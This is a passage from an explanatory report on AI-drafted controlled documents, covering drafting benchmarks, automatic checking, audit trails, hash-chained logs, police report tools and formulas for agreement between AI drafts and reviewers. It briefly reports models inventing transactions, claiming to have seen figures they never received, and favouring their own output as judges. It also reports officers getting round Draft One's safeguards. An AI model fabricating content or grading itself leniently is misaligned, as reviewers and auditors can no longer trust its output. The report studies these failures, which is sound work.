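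A benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives models long office projects with thousands of source files, supports the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. In the compliance report, such a detail might be an email explaining that the laboratory lost its twelfth sample.

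Training a model on an organisation's own documents does not remove the problem either. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 843 past plans for managing traffic around road works in Wisconsin. Training improved the drafts considerably, but the models still proposed too many measures and had trouble with cost estimates and project-specific reasons. Models with 14 billion parameters did little better than those with 7 or 8 billion. The researchers kept only the final version of each plan and removed the reviewers' comments, which is sensible for teaching a model what an approved plan looks like but discards the evidence of what reviewers objected to.

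### Reports on suspected money laundering

US financial institutions must report suspected money laundering, usually within 30 days of first detecting it. The report includes a narrative of who did what, when and how, which investigators assemble from transactions, customer records and messages. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts this narrative. The team had first tried giving raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. This worked on simple cases, but on complex ones the models invented transactions and conversations, even when instructed not to. Checking the drafts then took all the time that drafting had saved.

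Co-Investigator AI divides the work among several programs. One masks personal data before it goes to an outside model. Another estimates which crimes the case may involve, and specialised agents then look for patterns such as unusual payment volumes or locations. A language model writes the narrative from their results. A validation agent compares amounts, dates and identities with the original data, and a model checks whether the narrative is coherent. The agent reports possible problems to the investigator, who edits the draft before filing. Naik and colleagues avoided an "approve-and-go" design, but they do not describe a lock like the one on the motor manual.

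The checks on amounts and dates look sound because they go back to the source. The checks on patterns are weaker because they partly compare the narrative with the other agents' findings. If the location agent misses a transfer, the narrative will omit it too, and the comparison will show no discrepancy.

Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper divides the second figure by five and concludes that the system saves around 61% of investigators' time. This does not follow, because 3.06 is close to the middle of a scale from 1 to 5, and the same arithmetic would count the worst possible rating as a 20% saving. Without a control group or recorded times, the ratings only show that these investigators found the drafts moderately helpful. The paper also doesn't report how many errors the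 validation agent caught or missed, so it offers little evidence about how well validation works, which matters most before release.

### Ordinary code for the numbers

A firm can leave arithmetic to ordinary code instead of relying on a language model. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, did this for tables in clinical trial reports with PROVE, a system that checks documents instead of drafting them. If a table gives 12 of 48 patients as 30%, the code recalculates the percentage as 25% and reports the difference and its location. It also compares tables, for example to see whether two safety tables use the same number of patients. Such checks are needed because arithmetic mistakes can survive into final documents. The researchers cite published corrections of such mistakes in briefing documents for the FDA's cancer-drug advisers.

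Tables use different words for the same thing, so the code can't apply a rule to a row until the row's wording is matched to the standard terms. PROVE can use a language model for this matching, but the code, not the model, checks whether the number is right.

To test the system, Lu and colleagues generated ten artificial cancer-trial reports and planted 15 discrepancies in each. When the tables used the standard terms, every version of PROVE found all of them. When the researchers reworded the labels, the version that required exact matches found 53%, and a version that tolerated small spelling differences found 59%. The version that used a language model found all but one (99.3%) and reported no false ones. All the versions did the same calculations, so the model helped only by reading the labels.

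This is the most encouraging result for automatic checks so far, but the test was favourable because PROVE had rules for every type of planted error. It would have missed any other type, however well the model read the labels. Seven statisticians who checked the tables by hand, with up to an hour each, found 47% of the errors, but they had to look for errors of any type.

The misses with reworded labels probably occurred because the software did not recognise the row and so never applied the rule to it. For example, if the specification lists an "M4 hex bolt" and the draft calls it a "cap screw", a torque check might skip the step. A reviewer would see no flag and might assume that the number had passed. The software should therefore list the values it could not check next to the ones it found wrong.

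### Language models as checkers

Having a model read the whole draft and report mistakes is easier than writing rules, but less reliable. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each error contradicted other text or a figure in the same paper. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Telling them to cross-check numbers, claims and figures raised the detection rate to 22.2%.

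Results varied greatly by type of error. Under the ordinary prompt and with text alone, Pixtral-Large found 36% of contradictory numbers and Qwen 1%. Neither ever detected a reversed trend, such as a sentence stating that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received. Both models are fairly old, and current ones would probably find more. The study still shows that a model can write a fluent review while checking very little, and that the instruction matters, so a firm that wants torques compared should ask for that explicitly.

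Another risk is that a model checking its own drafts may be lenient. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models acting as judges tend to favour their own output.

#### Outdated references

A controlled document often cites others and must cite their current versions. Shah and colleagues tested whether models detect a citation to a document that another has replaced. They used 48 replacements among the technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose publisher records which standard replaced which. The models received the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new documents. When they also received a correct line from the record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, while a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

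The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. A lookup would miss all 24. The models could have identified most of them from the texts, but did much worse when they were also given the faulty record.

| Model | Caught from the texts alone | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
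|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

In most of the missed cases, the model passed the citation without comment. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not fix this. The warning helped three of the models, but it also led to false alarms again. Of 48 older standards that were still valid, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 and Gemini wrongly flagged 6. Neither had flagged any when the record appeared authoritative.

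It seems better to keep the two checks separate, with code looking up every citation in the register and a model that has not seen the register comparing the texts. Shah and colleagues did not test this combination, but judging by their counts, the lookup would catch the 24 replacements still in the record and Gemini or GPT-5.5 would catch 23 of the other 24, making 47 out of 48. A person would have to deal with some false alarms. The method would also miss more replacements where the new document has a different title, as when a factory renames its instructions while revising them. On the 15 such pairs in the test, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2 from the texts alone.

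### What to leave to an expert

Code can check anything the organisation has already recorded in a form that code can compare, and an expert has to supply the rest. The motor instruction and the compliance report contain examples of both.

| Error | Who or what can find it | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The draft gives 25 Nm and the specification gives 2.5 | Code compares the values | A correct specification |
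| The draft gives 2.5 foot-pounds (about 3.4 Nm) | Code compares the units | A unit stored with every value |
| The torque comes from a replaced drawing | Code looks up the drawing | A complete register |
| The report claims twelve months of results and the laboratory has eleven | Code counts the results | Access to the laboratory's data |
| The draft omits the warning to disconnect the power | Code, if someone has listed the warning as required | A complete list of required items |
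| The draft and the design record both omit the thread-locking compound | An expert | Knowledge of what vibration does to bolts |
| The bracket carries an electrical warning | An expert | Knowledge of what the part does |
| The report treats the missing month as unimportant | An expert | Knowledge of the plant and the permit |

A template can catch some omissions, but others need an expert. AutoIND left out the mandatory dose-formulation analysis every time, and a template with a compulsory field for it would have exposed the gap at once. Eser and colleagues recommend such a template. It could also have covered the process validation that Purolea's owner did not know about, if someone who knew the law had written the template. But a compulsory field only guarantees that some text is present. A model can fill it with a fluent paragraph that reports no result, and an expert still has to notice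 that.

Steps that nobody has listed are harder to check. It would probably help if the expert went through the job, at the bench or from the design, and listed what it requires before opening the draft. An assembler who has written "thread lock" on that list will look for it in the bolt step, even if the software has marked the step as complete.

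## What the log and version history must preserve

Suppose the assembler does notice that the draft omits the thread-locking compound, and adds it. The released instruction then contains the right step, but readers can't tell that the model omitted it and a person added it. If the model makes the same omission next month, the company can't see a pattern. It needs a separate record of how the text was produced. Part of that record is the version history, a list of approved versions and their dates, which most organisations already keep. The rest is the audit trail, a time-stamped record of who created, changed or approved what, kept so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed.

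### One revision of the motor instruction

For example, a company issues revision 4 of the motor instruction because of a new bolt. The model's draft gives the torque as 25 Nm, omits the thread-locking compound and puts an electrical warning on the bracket. The reviewer corrects all three mistakes, and a different person approves the result. The table lists the records the company would keep. The document numbers, names and dates are made up.

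| Field | Entry for revision 4 | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change request | Request 311, from the design engineer, new bolt | Why did the instruction change? |
| Source documents | Drawing D-204 revision F, torque specification T-118 revision C, parts list revision 9, with a copy of each | Which facts should the draft contain, and were the sources current? |
| Template and prompt | Template WI-07 version 3, and the full text sent to the model | What did the company ask the model to do, and what did it tell the model? |
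| Model and settings | The vendor's exact version name, the randomness setting, the length limit, the time of the request | Which other documents might have the same fault? |
| AI draft | The complete output, before anyone edited it | Which words came from the model? |
| Automatic checks | Each flag, and each value the software could not check | What did the reviewer know about? |
| Reviewer actions | R. Osei, 3 February, 10:42: "25 Nm" became "2.5 Nm", reason "T-118 revision C"; a similar entry for every other suggestion | What did the reviewer decide, and on what grounds? |
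| Sign-off | M. Lind, 4 February, 15:10 Central European Time, "approval", with a fingerprint of the file | Who approved exactly this text, and in what capacity? |
| Effective date | 9 February, with the list of assemblers trained by then | Which version applied when a given motor was built? |
| Version replaced | Revision 3, withdrawn 9 February | What did people follow before, and could anyone still have used it? |

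An auditor would usually work backwards through this record. If a bolt snaps in a motor built on 12 February, the auditor can use the build date to find revision 4, then trace its sign-off, edits, draft and sources. If the released text wrongly gives 25 Nm, the auditor can distinguish three causes that look identical in the PDF. If the specification is wrong, other instructions that cite it are probably wrong too, and the company would correct the specification. If the specification is right but the AI draft is wrong, the reviewer missed a model error, and the company would examine other drafts from that model. If the draft was right but a person mistyped the number while editing, the company would start rerunning the automatic checks after every edit.

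Many systems log only changes, so accepted suggestions have no entry. An auditor then can't tell whether the reviewer judged a sentence to be right or never got to it. The log should therefore record each acceptance too, even though an acceptance doesn't prove that anyone read the sentence. The company also needs these entries to calculate an agreement rate. If a reviewer adds a step, such as applying thread-locking compound, the log needs an entry with an empty "old text" field, or the statistics will omit the addition.

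Reviewers tend to fill the reason field with "error" or "updated", and an auditor learns nothing from either. Choosing from a short list, such as wrong value, missing step, unsupported statement and wording, with a space for the source, takes the reviewer a few seconds and makes the reasons easy to count. In the model field, the company should save the exact version name that the vendor returns and the time of the request, because vendors often offer a general model name that points to whichever version is current. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the company can at least use the request times to separate the drafts from before and after the suspected change.

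A compliance report needs nearly the same record, with the filing date in place of the effective date. The saved sources include the laboratory's results, so anyone can check whether there are eleven or twelve.

### What the rules on electronic records require

#### The United States

Drug manufacturers have had binding rules on electronic records for almost 30 years. *Part 11* (1997) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require a firm to keep. It covers a drug's master production record but not the instruction for an ordinary motor.

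Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of each operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, so if someone corrects 25 to 2.5, the 25 has to stay readable. The firm must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but it continued to enforce the signature provisions and the underlying manufacturing rules.

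*§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. An engineer who prompted the model and edited its output should therefore sign for authorship, not approval. Section 11.70 requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it to another record by ordinary means.

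Part 11 fits AI drafting imperfectly because it was written around what operators do. An engineer's request for a draft is an operator action, but the audit trail section does not mention the prompt, the model version or the settings. A firm could also argue that no FDA rule requires an unapproved draft as a record. A firm could therefore have a respectable Part 11 audit trail and no copy of what the model wrote.

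#### The European Union

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the counterpart to Part 11, covers computerised systems in drug manufacturing and is less strict about audit trails. A firm should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in a record of all relevant changes and deletions, and should document the reason for each. Electronic signatures must be permanently linked to their record and include the time and date. An explanation for manufacturers, *Content of an Audit Trail / Must an Audit Trail be printable?*, summarises the European requirements as who changed what, when and how, the original and changed values, and the reason. It also interprets the annex as requiring everything to be printable. For an AI draft, that would mean an export showing the draft and the edits side by side, because an inspector can do little with a raw database file.

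PIC/S's draft revision of *Annex 11* would remove most of the discretion. If users can create, change or delete data in a system, it should log their actions automatically, prompt for a reason whenever someone changes a value, and prevent users from editing the log. But the draft, too, is about the actions of people, so a log that follows it would record the reviewer's correction of the torque much more reliably than the model's original mistake.

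The revision has taken longer than Annex 22, the annex on AI, partly because it drew about 2,900 comments, more than twice as many as Annex 22. Paris reported that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted the comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. Under the EMA work plan, the final text is due at the European Commission by the end of December. The revision was still in progress on 25 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*, so the 2011 text remains in force for human medicines. Since 16 July 2026, makers of veterinary medicines have been subject to stricter rules under a separate EU regulation, which has its own annex on computerised systems and data integrity. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* notes that what used to be guidance is now directly applicable law.

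The AI Act instead requires logs from the AI system itself. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. These logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers to retain the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on organisations that use the system.

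These articles don't apply yet and won't cover most drafting tools. They would also be a poor model for document control. Six months is far too short a time to keep the log for an instruction that assemblers may follow for ten years, and a log of system events doesn't have to include the draft or the reviewer's edits.

### Tying a signature to one file

A sign-off covers one exact version. A cryptographic hash can establish which version that was, but a file name such as "motor_rev4_final.pdf" can't. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, but moving one decimal point changes the value completely. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody is publicly known to have found two different files that share one.

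To sign revision 4, the approver and the software would go through these steps:

1. The software produces the final PDF and locks it.
2. It calculates the file's hash.
3. It shows the approver that PDF, and the approver enters a password again to sign.
4. It stores the approver's name, the time, the meaning of the signature and the hash as one record.
5. Anyone who later doubts a copy calculates its hash and compares the result with the stored one.

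If the two hashes differ, the copy is not the file that the approver signed. A database administrator could still replace both the file and the stored hash. A digital signature makes this harder. The approver uses a private key, which is a secret number, to turn the hash into a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. The administrator would need that private key to forge a signature for the replacement file. This protection is lost if the administrator also controls the software that holds everyone's private keys.

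If people sign a printed page to approve an electronic record, PIC/S's draft suggests printing the record's hash on that page. If the record were later altered, its hash would no longer match the printed one.

Comparing hashes can mislead in two ways. First, opening a PDF and saving it again may change hidden data such as the modification date, which changes the hash even though the text is the same. The company should therefore archive the exact file, never a re-saved copy. The second problem is more dangerous. If the instruction on the assembler's screen fetches its torque from a live database, the signed file contains only a link, so someone can change the torque from 2.5 to 25 without changing the file's hash. The software should write the value into the file before the approver signs.

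### Chaining the log entries

A hash protects one file. To protect a whole log, software can include each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, record i is the new entry, and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 37, add the new record as a number, and keep the last three digits. It starts from 100 and takes torques in tenths of a newton-metre, so 25 Nm becomes 250.

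| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI draft gives 25 Nm (250) | 37 × 100 + 250 = 3,950 | 950 |
| 2 | Reviewer changes it to 2.5 Nm (25) | 37 × 950 + 25 = 35,175 | 175 |
| 3 | Approver signs revision 4 (4) | 37 × 175 + 4 = 6,479 | 479 |

Suppose someone changes entry 1 to 2.5 Nm to hide the model's mistake. An auditor who recalculates the entry's hash gets 37 × 100 + 25 = 3,725, which gives 725, but the log has 950. If the forger replaces the 950 with 725, entry 2's hash no longer matches, because 37 × 725 + 25 = 26,850, which gives 850 instead of 175. If the forger corrects that too, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because 37 × 850 + 4 = 31,454, which gives 454 instead of 479.

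The forger can replace that last hash too, making the whole chain consistent again, so an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. But if the company had sent the original hash, 479, to its outside auditor on the day of the sign-off, the auditor could compare it with the 454 now in the log and detect the change.

(The toy function would be useless in practice. A forger could change the first record from 250 to 1,250 and get 950 again. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is not feasible by any known method.)

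The protection therefore depends on someone outside the company's control holding the latest hash. A company can send it every evening to an auditor, a customer or a commercial time-stamping service. The recipient learns nothing about the contents, since the hash is only a number. Entries made after the company sends one hash can still be rewritten until it sends the next. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect deletion of the newest entries. If someone removes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain, and only a person who holds the latest hash, 479, can tell that an entry is missing.

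A chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, such as "checked against T-118" from a reviewer who never opened the specification. It also can't correct a timestamp from a computer clock that was an hour wrong, or show that the approver phoned the reviewer and told them to hurry up. Independent records help with some of these problems. For example, the document system may show whether the reviewer opened T-118 that morning.

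None of the rules above requires a hash chain. A small factory with restricted administrator rights, a locked log and off-site backups may have enough protection without one. A chain is easier to justify when the people who can edit the database would also be blamed for a bad release.

### Why a saved prompt is not enough

The log must preserve the AI's draft as well as the prompt and the model's name, because the draft often can't be regenerated from those two alone.

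A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, but many systems let the user set this randomness, called the temperature, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word. In principle, the same prompt should then produce the same text.

A model may return different texts for the same request, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking it to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

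The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two words that were almost equally probable, and everything after that word may differ.

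He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The change slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. An organisation that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable drafts if it also freezes the software and probably the hardware. A customer of a hosted service usually can't control these.

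Providers also retire hosted models. OpenAI offered developers a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and ended their access that July. An instruction drafted with it could still be in use in 2035.

The auditor wants to know what the reviewer saw on screen on 3 February, and a saved copy of the draft shows that directly. Even a perfect rerun would only show what the model writes in response to the same prompt. The prompt and settings are still worth keeping because they help explain mistakes. For example, the prompt shows whether the model copied the wrong value of 25 Nm or changed the correct value of 2.5 Nm.

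### First drafts of police reports

The sharpest public argument about keeping AI drafts concerns police reports. The question of which words came from the model is the same for police reports as for work instructions, although a police report records one event and a prosecutor may use it to charge someone.

Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of the product in July 2025, Draft One did not keep its drafts. Officers who used another vendor's records system copied the text into the report, and the draft was lost when the browser window closed. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design" because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

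Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes Axon as saying that Draft One mirrors existing practice, in which a department saves only the final, approved report. One of Axon's managers added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a word processor has one author, while a Draft One report combines text from the software and the officer. If the report contains a falsehood, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can check whether the software wrote it.

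EFF has the stronger argument, at least for the first draft. No witness can testify about why a model chose a phrase in the way that an officer can testify about a sentence he wrote and deleted. A case from Frederick, Colorado, shows the practical effect of not having the first draft. Axon told the police there about a bug that had let officers, on at least three occasions, bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports. With the original drafts, the department could have checked whether those officers had changed anything.

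#### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, a law enforcement agency that uses AI to write all or part of an official report must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. The report must name the AI program and include a disclosure in fixed wording. The officer must sign the report to verify that he or she reviewed its contents and that the facts are true.

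An earlier text of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required the software to retain every change and identify who made it. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police union group, objected to the work and liability of keeping every draft, interim and final version, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). It welcomed the narrower law. The Fresno police, who already used Draft One, did not expect the law to be especially burdensome.

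The compromise keeps only the first draft and the signed report. A defence lawyer can compare them to find every difference in wording, but can't tell from them when an edit was made, why, or whether a supervisor asked for it. That may be acceptable for a report that one officer edits and signs. It would be too little for the motor instruction, because the reviewer and approver are different people and the reason for a new torque value is much of the evidence.

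#### What Draft One now keeps

Axon added draft retention in response to the new legislation. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the setting as off by default, so that the software does not store drafts before an agency has updated its policies. A California agency has to turn it on. The software then saves the original draft but none of the edited versions.

The audit trail has improved in other ways. EFF had found no way to list all the officers who used Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not identify their AI-written reports, whereas the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure text. The current software can produce a usage report for all users, and it logs the incident type the officer entered with each request. If an agency blocks AI drafts for violent crimes and an officer relabels the incident to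 get one, the log records both requests. This is a good reason to log refused requests as well as successful ones.

Draft One still leaves a serious gap in the record of inputs. Before it writes a draft, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. The log shows that the officer added details, but the software does not store the words. Suppose the saved draft states that the driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions alcohol on the recording. The statement might come from the officer's added details, or the model might have invented it, and a reviewer can't tell which from the first draft alone. California's law does not require the agency to keep those details. A company that uses AI to draft work instructions should therefore save everything that went into the prompt, including what the engineer typed at the last minute.

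The officer can also ask for a shorter or longer draft, or add details and try again, before inserting the text into the report. Axon's guide does not explain whether the software keeps each draft. Keeping them all would be safest for a controlled document, because a reviewer might want to question an engineer's choice of one draft out of five.

### Privacy, storage and lawsuits

Keeping every draft takes little storage. A six-step instruction takes up about two kilobytes of text, so a company with 5,000 such instructions and ten AI drafts of each would need about 100 megabytes. Source documents are much bigger, but the company can store each version once and refer to it by its hash.

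Privacy is a better objection, because a prompt for a deviation report may contain a patient's complaint or the name of the operator who made the mistake. The log can also show how many seconds each reviewer spent on each draft. Auditors can use these times to spot a rushed review, but a manager could use them to push reviewers to work faster. It seems sensible to let auditors see individual times and give line managers only team totals. The log should also record each time someone opens or exports it, much as Draft One logs downloads of original drafts.

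Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, but the chain exposes any deletion. The usual solution is to keep the text outside the chain and put only its hash inside, so that the company can delete the text and the chain will still verify. However, someone could work out a short deleted text by hashing every likely value, such as all the torques from 0.1 to 50 Nm, and looking for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete the number together with the text.

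Deletion rules can also erase part of the record by accident. Draft One can be set to delete a draft automatically when the agency deletes the underlying video. If the agency keeps reports longer than videos, this deletes the draft before the report, which would break the law in California. Axon advises such agencies to leave the setting off. Redacting a narrative when part of an incident is sealed also deletes the whole original draft unless someone has downloaded it. For a work instruction, the retention period should start when the company withdraws the version and last at least as long as anyone might use a product built under that version.

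The remaining objection to keeping drafts is that they may have to be disclosed in lawsuits, the reason Axon gave for discarding them. The concern is reasonable. If a bolt snaps and injures someone, the injured person's lawyer can ask for the drafts, and 40 drafts with a torque of 25 Nm would look bad even if reviewers had corrected every one. But the same drafts would show that the review worked. Without them, the company would have only signatures as evidence that anyone checked. California reduced one of the risks by law, so that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. Companies have no such statute, but they can mark every saved draft as unapproved machine output to keep it from being mistaken for the company's position.

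A vendor can also have records that its customer lacks. In a June 2025 document for agencies in one of its improvement programmes, Axon (2025) described comparing Draft One's drafts with the submitted reports and storing the results. The company could therefore study how officers edited its drafts, while the officers' own departments could not look up any of them. Customers buying a drafting tool should ask for the drafts and edits in an exportable format, and for a written answer on what the vendor keeps.

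A company may delete old drafts on a fixed schedule if no law requires it to keep them. But US federal courts require it to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can impose penalties if they are lost. The log therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for a single document, and someone has to use it as soon as the company learns, for example, that a snapped bolt has injured an assembler.

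## How to calculate agreement between AI and reviewer

The log for revision 4 of the motor instruction shows what the reviewer did with each AI suggestion. Once a company has entries for a few hundred suggestions, it can calculate an agreement rate by dividing the number the reviewer agreed with by the total. The rate is easy to misread because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it gets the highest possible rate.

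### The basic formulas

Suppose a reviewer has decided on N suggestions, accepting A of them unchanged, editing E and rejecting R, so that N = A + E + R. Then:

agreement rate = A / N

usable rate = (A + E) / N

For example, ten instructions with six steps each contain 60 suggestions. If the reviewer accepts 48, edits 9 and rejects 3, the agreement rate is 80% and the usable rate is 95%. The usable rate overstates the AI's accuracy because it counts a step as usable even if the reviewer had to correct a torque value high enough to snap the bolt. Suggestions without a logged decision should be excluded from N.

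Edit distance measures how much the reviewer changed. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. The researchers behind *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) used it to measure people's edits to AI-written abstracts. Software builds it up from shorter pieces of text. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of the draft and the first j characters of the final text, then:

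d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, and d(i−1, j−1) + c

Here c is 0 if character i of the draft matches character j of the final text, and 1 if it doesn't. The first option deletes a character, the second inserts one, and the last keeps or replaces one. The calculation starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j.

Draft retention looks at the same edits from the draft's side:

draft retention = characters of the AI draft that survive in the released document / characters in the AI draft

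A company can count words instead of characters, as long as it does so consistently. It should first remove the template's own headings and standard warnings, because they stay in the document whatever the model writes. The agreement rate also depends on whether the company divides by the length of the AI draft or the length of the final text. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a case in which a person completed a form from an AI draft. Excluding the form's own text, 7.9% of the draft survived, but 20.5% of the person's text came from the draft.

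Similarity scores can also mislead because text written without the AI draft does not score zero against it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of security tickets, reports that tickets analysts wrote from scratch still scored about 50% against the AI draft, because both texts named the same addresses and machines. A company could find its own baseline by comparing AI drafts with instructions that people wrote for the same job without seeing the drafts.

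### One decimal point

The sentence "Tighten the four M4 hex bolts to 2.5 Nm." has 40 characters. If someone deletes the decimal point, the edit distance is 1 and draft retention is 97.5%, but the specified torque is ten times too high. Changing "Tighten" to "Fasten" is harmless but has a larger edit distance, 4.

In revision 4, the model left out the decimal point and the reviewer added it. The reviewer kept every character of the draft's sentence, so its draft retention was 100% despite the mistake. Moving a step, by contrast, can produce a high edit count even though the wording stays the same. If the reviewer moves "Disconnect the power." from the end of the instruction to the beginning, the software may count up to 42 edits, with 21 characters deleted and 21 inserted. That edit might save someone's life, but moving a note about tidying the bench would produce a similar count.

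Text similarity can stay high even when a reviewer makes a substantive change. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* found that when security analysts mainly removed the AI's recommended action, the median report still kept 97.9% of the draft by the study's similarity measure.

A company therefore needs to weight edits by severity. It might give a change of wording a weight of 0, a correction that prevents confusion 1, one that prevents a damaged product 10, and one that prevents an injury 100. Then:

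severity-weighted correction rate = sum of the weights of all corrections / N

Suppose reviewers change the wording of 60 steps in one set of 600, and correct six torque values in another set of 600. The agreement rates are 90% and 99%, which favors the second set. The weighted disagreement rates are 0 and 0.1, which favors the first.

The weights are a matter of judgement. A weight of 100 implies that one possible injury matters as much as ten damaged motors, and not everyone would accept that, so it seems better to report the number of corrections in each class and use the weighted rate only as a summary. Reviewers in a hurry may also classify their own edits carelessly. Software can help by treating any edit to a number, a unit, a warning or the word "not" as severe until someone other than the reviewer downgrades it.

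### Steps, whole documents and omissions

The agreement rate falls as the unit gets bigger. If reviewers accept 95% of steps, and the outcomes are independent, they will accept 0.95^6 = 74% of six-step instructions without a change, but only 13% of 40-step instructions, even though the model has done equally well on both. Mistakes tend to cluster in particular documents, so the real fall would probably be smaller. A company still can't compare one vendor's rate per step with another's rate per document.

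Counting changed documents and measuring the amount of change can even put two sets of documents in opposite order. Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, had radiologists check chest X-ray reports that GPT-4 had rewritten into a standard format. They measured similarity as:

similarity = 2 × matching words / total words in both texts

The radiologists changed the findings sections more often than the summaries (70.4% compared with 55.8%). They rewrote the summaries more heavily, though, with an average similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.88 for the findings.

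Omissions distort the rate as well. If the draft has six correct steps but leaves out the thread-locking compound, a reviewer who accepts all six and adds the compound has an agreement rate of 100%. The company can add the number of missing items, M, to the denominator:

agreement rate including omissions = A / (N + M)

That gives 6/7, or 86%. The correction includes only omissions that somebody noticed, so a reviewer who misses them will make the AI look better. For a sample of documents, the company can instead take an expert's own list of what the job requires and calculate the share of those items that the draft contains.

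### Two reviewers and 507 findings

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for a full calculation. It evaluates an AI agent built at the University of Illinois Chicago to document what ten researchers had achieved after receiving career-development awards. The agent searched databases and the web, recorded each finding with its source, and summarized the research's benefits in one sentence per finding. A mistake in these impact reports is embarrassing but unlikely to injure anyone, so the agreement rates are a poor guide to those for work instructions, though the method of calculation is the same.

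Two staff members who normally handle this reporting each reviewed all 507 findings. They worked independently, and were supposed to open every source before choosing to accept, edit or reject. Both found 414 findings usable, meaning that they accepted or edited them. Both rejected 31, and they split on the other 62. From each reviewer's own rejection rate (10.1% for Reviewer A and 14.4% for Reviewer B), it follows that the counts were:

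| | B: usable | B: rejected | Total |
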